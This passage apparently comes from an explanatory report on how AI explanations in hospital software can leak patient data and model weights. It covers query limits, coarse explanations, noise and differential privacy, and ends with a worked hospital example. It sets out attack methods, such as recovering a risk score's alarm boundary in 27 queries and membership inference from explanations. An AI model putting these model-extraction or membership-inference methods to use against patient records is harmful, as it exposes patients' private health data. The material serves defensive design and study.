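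The ruling would not normally cover a doctor who decides with the help of AI, and its procedure is far too slow for decisions on a ward. A similar procedure could suit later disputes, for example if a patient claims that a hospital wrongly followed a risk score and the score's maker refuses to explain it.

### Signed-in users and query limits

In clinical use, the simplest protection is to control who can request explanations and for which patients. A hospital can record each request, require staff to sign in, and let them open explanations only for patients in their care.

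Taking the inputs straight from the patient's record helps even more, because most copying attacks depend on choosing inputs freely. It also stops users from typing in false laboratory results, although the hospital should log any value that staff correct by hand.

How much a query limit helps depends on how many queries the attack needs. Copying a ResNet took 2.5 million explained answers in the experiment described earlier. A radiology department that reads 300 scans a day would need almost 23 years to produce that many, so even a generous limit would stop the attack. With a limit of 100 answers a day per user, an attack that needs 1,000 could finish in ten days, or in one day if ten users shared the work. Copying the three-weight deterioration score takes one explained answer, so no usable limit would prevent it.

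Query limits do almost nothing against a membership attack such as XposedMIA, which needs only one explained answer per person. Protection against such an attack has to come from how developers train the model or from what the explanation contains.

Access controls can also interfere with care. A doctor covering three wards at night may open many more explanations than usual, and a lockout during an emergency could harm a patient. A hospital can reduce this risk by never limiting access to the risk scores themselves, and by alerting its security staff to unusual use of explanations before it blocks anyone.

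### Coarser explanations

A maker can show less detail. The ward screen could show lactate as the main reason for the alarm and heart rate as the second, instead of listing contributions of 2.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The nurse can still check both against the patient, but an attacker can no longer divide a contribution by an input to get a weight.

Coarse explanations mostly just slow attackers down. Suppose the deterioration score accepts typed inputs and shows only whether the alarm is on. An attacker can hold two inputs at the average and search for the value of the third at which the alarm starts. By halving the range with each query, the attacker can locate that value to within about 0.01 on a range of 5 in nine queries. Repeating the search for each input takes 27 queries in total and gives crossing points of 4 for age, 1.67 for lactate and 2.5 for heart rate. Those three points define the alarm's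 whole boundary, so the attacker can find it without seeing any explanations.

For images, a maker can base the explanation on fewer, larger regions of the scan. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a map of 16 squares contains 16 numbers, while a map of every pixel contains about 50,000. *DeepLeak*, the 2026 study of leakage from 15 explanation methods, found that SHAP leaked less about the training data when it divided each image into fewer segments, but the explanations also became less useful by the study's measure. Each of the 16 squares on the X-ray would be 56 pixels wide, so the map could not separate a small nodule from the healthy lung around it.

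This loss is easier to accept because detailed displays did not reliably improve decisions in the clinical trials. A maker may therefore be able to remove detail that helps attackers but is hardly used by clinicians, though it would have to test this for its own product.

### Noise, clipping and masking

Other defences alter the numbers in an explanation after the software has calculated them. *DeepLeak* applies three of them in order:

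- Clipping cuts any very large attribution down to a fixed ceiling, so that extreme values cannot give a training record away.
- Masking sets very small attributions to zero.
- Random noise then blurs what remains.

The researchers applied these steps to methods with no settings, such as plain saliency maps. For methods like SHAP and LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less. They report cutting leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent, although some individual results fell to zero.

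The table shows some of the researchers' results on small colour photographs. Each figure is the share of training images that an attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other images. The last column gives the results for a model trained with differential privacy instead.

| Explanation method | Usual settings | After hardening | Private training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
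| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.94% | 1.34% | 0.80% |
| ProtoDash, which shows typical examples | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors, which gives if-then rules | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

The figures for the usual settings are close to a worst case. In the main experiments, the attacker had part of the model's training data, and the researchers reported the best of 20 attempts. When they used a more conventional version of the attack on seven of the methods, it found only 0.07 to 0.52 percent of training images. The defences also have no formal guarantee. The researchers chose the settings by testing them against their own attack, so a different attack might succeed.

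The claim that the explanations stayed useful is weaker. The study reports an average loss of at most 3.3 percent, but it measured usefulness by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. By that measure, a map identical for every patient would be perfect. Adding noise alone also improved the score on road signs. It made saliency maps 88 percent less sensitive to small changes, which the researchers explain by saying that the noise drowned those changes out. Masking alone made the maps more than twice as sensitive. No clinician judged any of the explanations, and none of the images were medical.

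These steps can distort a useful explanation. In the deterioration score, age contributes 0.5, lactate 2.4 and heart rate 0.8. Capping contributions at 1 reduces lactate to 1.0, and masking those below 0.6 removes age. The screen then shows lactate and heart rate as nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.8, although lactate contributed three times as much.

If we then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each contribution, heart rate would rank above lactate about 39 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent with the same noise but no clipping. The most extreme contribution is both the most likely to reveal a record and the one the doctor most needs to see.

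Adding noise to explanations can hurt the honest user more than the attacker. A nurse who looks at an explanation once gets the full noise, while an attacker who can request the same explanation 100 times can average the results and cut the noise to a tenth. The maker can prevent this by storing the first explanation and showing it again, but an attacker who can type in the inputs could change a value slightly and get a new one. Noise therefore works best with query limits and inputs that users can't edit.

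### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy replaces this guesswork with a proof. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. A small ε means that the trained model would probably have looked much the same without any one patient's data. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the model's weights at each training step, then adding random noise to the combined change.

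The privacy guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a patient was in the data. Ignoring δ, the attacker can end up at most 73 percent sure if ε is 1, 95 percent sure if it is 3, and more than 99.99 percent sure if it is 10. The *DeepLeak* comparison used values of 8 to 10 for private training. This training often sharply reduced the success of the measured attacks, but the formal guarantee at those values allows almost any attack to succeed. It also lowered the model's performance by 2.5 to 10 percent, depending on the dataset.

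*Explanations Leak* measured the downside using recordings of brain activity and a network that predicts whether a person's eyes are open. The table gives the accuracy of the network and of a membership attack on it.

| Privacy budget ε | Network's accuracy | Attack without explanations | Attack with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
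| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

At ε = 3, privacy noise lowered the network's accuracy by nine points, and releasing counterfactuals undid the protection the noise had provided. The attack figures are rough, however. On an even mix of members and non-members, 26 percent would be worse than random guessing. The attack with counterfactuals also did slightly better at ε = 3 than with no privacy noise.

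The protection was probably lost because the guarantee covered the network but not the software that explained it. Anything calculated from a differentially private model alone keeps the model's guarantee, however many explanations users request. But NICE, the counterfactual program in this experiment, starts from real records, and the researchers built it on the training data. The ProtoDash result fits this explanation, since ProtoDash picks its examples from a dataset and private training of the model reduced its leakage only from 14.90 to 13.84 percent. A maker that uses differential privacy should therefore check whether its explanations use patient records directly, including the reference patients that SHAP uses to fill in missing inputs.

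Under private training, the counterfactuals stayed about as close to the original record and changed about as many inputs as before. The researchers didn't test them with users, but they recommend doing so. A counterfactual can also stay close to the record and change few inputs while describing a network that is now wrong more often.

*Explanations Leak* also tested active learning as a way to expose fewer patients. Developers start training with a small part of the data and repeatedly add the records the model is least certain about. The brain-activity network reached 95 percent accuracy with about 77 percent of the available records, and a network that located people indoors from Wi-Fi signals needed only 10 percent. An attacker can't identify a patient as part of the training data if the developers never used that patient's record. However, the records with the most uncertain predictions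 may often belong to unusual patients, whom membership attacks already tend to expose most, so active learning might mainly leave out patients who were at less risk.

### What the noise hides from a clinician

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so patterns that appear in only a few records are hard to learn. In medicine, those patterns may be the most valuable.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of patients with a certain disease who had a particular symptom. Among n patients, one person can change that share by at most 1/n. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 / (n · ε). At ε = 1, this is about 0.07 percentage points for 2,000 patients, too little for a doctor to notice, but about 35 points for four patients, which makes the figure almost useless.

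The same problem arises when a network is trained on data from only a few patients with a rare disease. It may stay accurate on average while becoming less accurate for those patients, and its explanations will reflect what it failed to learn. If private training has kept the network from learning the link between a rare drug reaction and a blood result, even a perfectly faithful attribution will give that result no weight. The doctor might take this as evidence that the result is harmless.

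Makers that use differential privacy should therefore report accuracy for each patient group with and without it. More data would reduce the conflict between privacy and accuracy, since noise that would obscure the data of 4 patients hardly affects results from 2,000. For a disease with only a few hundred known patients, a maker may have to choose between protecting them from inference and building a model that works for them. It could instead explain the risk to those patients and ask their permission.

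### Models that anyone can read

The problem is more basic for an inherently interpretable model, because the explanation is the model itself. Hiding the weights would remove the reason for choosing such a model, and an attacker could recover them with a few queries anyway.

The maker can't keep the formula secret, but it still has some protection from competitors. In the United States, a competitor that copied the score and sold it as a medical device would need its own FDA authorisation, although it might use the original product as its point of comparison. The maker would also keep its clinical data, its links to hospital software and its name. Whether that is enough to pay for development depends on the product.

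A readable model often protects the privacy of the patients in its training data better than a large network does, because a few weights can't store individual records. But a readable model with many fine details can still expose patients. If an additive model has a separate step in its age curve for 97-year-olds, and the training data included only one 97-year-old, the step describes that patient. A decision tree branch that contains only one person reveals information in the same way. Developers can merge such steps and branches until each covers a reasonable number of people.

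Makers can also train a readable model with differential privacy. *Explanations Leak* cites earlier researchers who did this with Explainable Boosting Machines and achieved promising accuracy. This suits patient privacy well because the model's curves are the explanation, so the guarantee covers everything a clinician sees. Hospitals can also print and consult the curves as often as they like without using up more of the privacy budget. However, noise can put a bump in a curve where there were few patients, and an expert looking for another asthma rule might mistake it for a medical finding. The maker should mark those parts of the curve as uncertain.

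### One hospital, from filing to bedside

Suppose a company replaces the three-input deterioration score with a neural network that uses 40 measurements from the health record to score every ward patient each hour. Because the network warns of emergencies, it would be a medical device in the United States.

Before filing, the company attacks its own model with and without explanations. It finds that exact attributions help an attacker recognise training records, but that naming the three main reasons in words gives the attacker almost no extra help, so it chooses the verbal explanations. It also tries differential privacy, but accuracy falls sharply for patients with kidney failure, so it collects more of their records before trying again.

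The FDA receives the architecture, the training settings and the results of those attacks. The public summary and the instructions give accuracy by patient group, the mix of patients in the training data and the type of model. If a later version used another company's language model to write handover notes, that company could file the model's details with the FDA itself, provided the master file proposal goes ahead.

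The hospital tests the product on its own past patients before buying it. The hospital's security team signs a confidentiality agreement and then studies the architecture. The weights stay on the company's server, and the hospital sends patients' measurements there without names. This arrangement protects the weights but makes the ward dependent on a network connection, so the hospital keeps its old scoring chart for outages.

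The product calculates 9,600 scores a day for the hospital's 400 beds. The hospital doesn't limit scores and counts only the explanations that staff open, usually about 20 per nurse per shift.

When the alarm sounds for a patient, the nurse signs in and reads that the main reasons are a raised lactate, a fast pulse and a falling blood pressure, each shown with its value and the time it was measured. She sees that the lactate sample is six hours old, orders a new one and calls the doctor. The explanation leaves out the model's weights and gradients and other patients' records, which would not help her.

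The system stores the exact attributions and the model version in a locked log. If the patient later complains, an investigator can check what the network calculated, and the patient can get a plain-language explanation. The attributions stay out of the discharge letter because an outsider could use them to infer test results that the letter doesn't mention.

A week later, someone uses a stolen password to open explanations from outside the building. After 60 explanations in an hour, the system slows down and alerts the security team. The thief gets 60 short lists of reasons, with the measured values beside them. That is far too little to copy the network, but it is a serious breach of 60 patients' privacy. The values from their records do more harm than anything the explanations reveal about the model.

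These measures would not stop everyone. A hospital that supplied training records knows some of the patients in the training data, and an employee there might need only one answer from the network per person to test whether other people's records were used too. The company's best protection against that employee is to train a network that does not memorise patients' records, and it has to do this before it files anything.
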